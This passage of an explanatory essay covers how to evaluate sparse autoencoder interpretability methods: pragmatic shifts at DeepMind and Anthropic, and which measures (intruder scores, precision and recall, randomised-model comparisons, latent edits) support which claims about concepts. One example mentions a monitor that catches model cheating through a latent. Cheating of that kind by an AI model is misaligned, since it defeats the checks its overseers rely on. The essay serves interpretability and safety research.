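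Others would judge methods by whether they help with a practical task. In the post that launched SAEBench, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues called performance on such tasks a robust signal of usefulness. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has gone further, describing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering of models and towards solving safety problems directly, with empirical feedback on progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team tests its work on proxy tasks using today's models.

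*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of a model's mechanisms, which it pursued by breaking the model into interpretable components. In December 2026, it said it now gives more weight to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Another is that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

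These are good reasons to change what a team works on, but they don't show which concepts are real. A monitor could reliably catch cheating with a latent that mixes cheating with a particular style of code, and it would be useful until the style changed. Usefulness also depends on what the method is compared with. Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes, for example, added nothing on average to ordinary probes. Unlike success on the other measures, success on a practical task matters even if nobody agrees on what a concept is.

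### Choosing measures for each claim

An evaluator can avoid many of these disputes by deciding which claim to test before choosing a measure. Reconstruction, L0 and the share of dead latents belong in every report because they reveal failed training, but they are not enough to support any of the four claims about a concept.

An evaluator who wants to show that people recognise what a concept's examples have in common should report human intruder scores for randomly drawn latents, separately for strong and weak activations. The same judges should see examples from random directions. If the dictionary is too large for this, a language model can judge most of the latents, provided the evaluator checks a sample of its answers against people's. If the evaluator also claims to know what the concept is, they should add a description score, with near misses among the test passages.

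If the claim is that a latent tracks a factor in the data, precision and recall against human labels are the main evidence. Reporting both is better than reporting F1 alone, because F1 doesn't show whether a latent misses cases or raises false alarms. Evaluators also need to compare these figures with those from an untrained dictionary of the same size, and to test the latent on inputs where only one attribute changes, such as edited images. For the units latent in GPT-2, they could replace "40 kilograms" with "40 chairs" and check that the latent stops activating. To compare whole methods, they can also measure how well each one recovers the factors built into artificial data, using both the MCC and F1.

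The claim that the model learned the concept requires a comparison with a randomised model, and a comparison with a random dictionary is not a substitute. The evaluator should run the same label or description test on both models, using concepts that can't be identified from a single token. Training several SAEs on each model then shows whether the difference between the models is larger than the variation between runs.

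To test the claim that the model's behaviour depends on the concept, the evaluator should edit the latents and report the intended effect and the side effects separately, alongside the scores for no edit and for equally strong edits to random latents. It also helps to test whether the description matches the latent's effect on the output.

To compare two methods on any of these claims, an evaluator needs several training runs of each, at matched L0, and one main measure chosen in advance. If two measures of the same claim still disagree, the evaluator should look at the latents on which the measures differ most. For the two image measures, the evaluator would show people the concepts with varied phrases but similar pictures and ask whether they see one thing or several.
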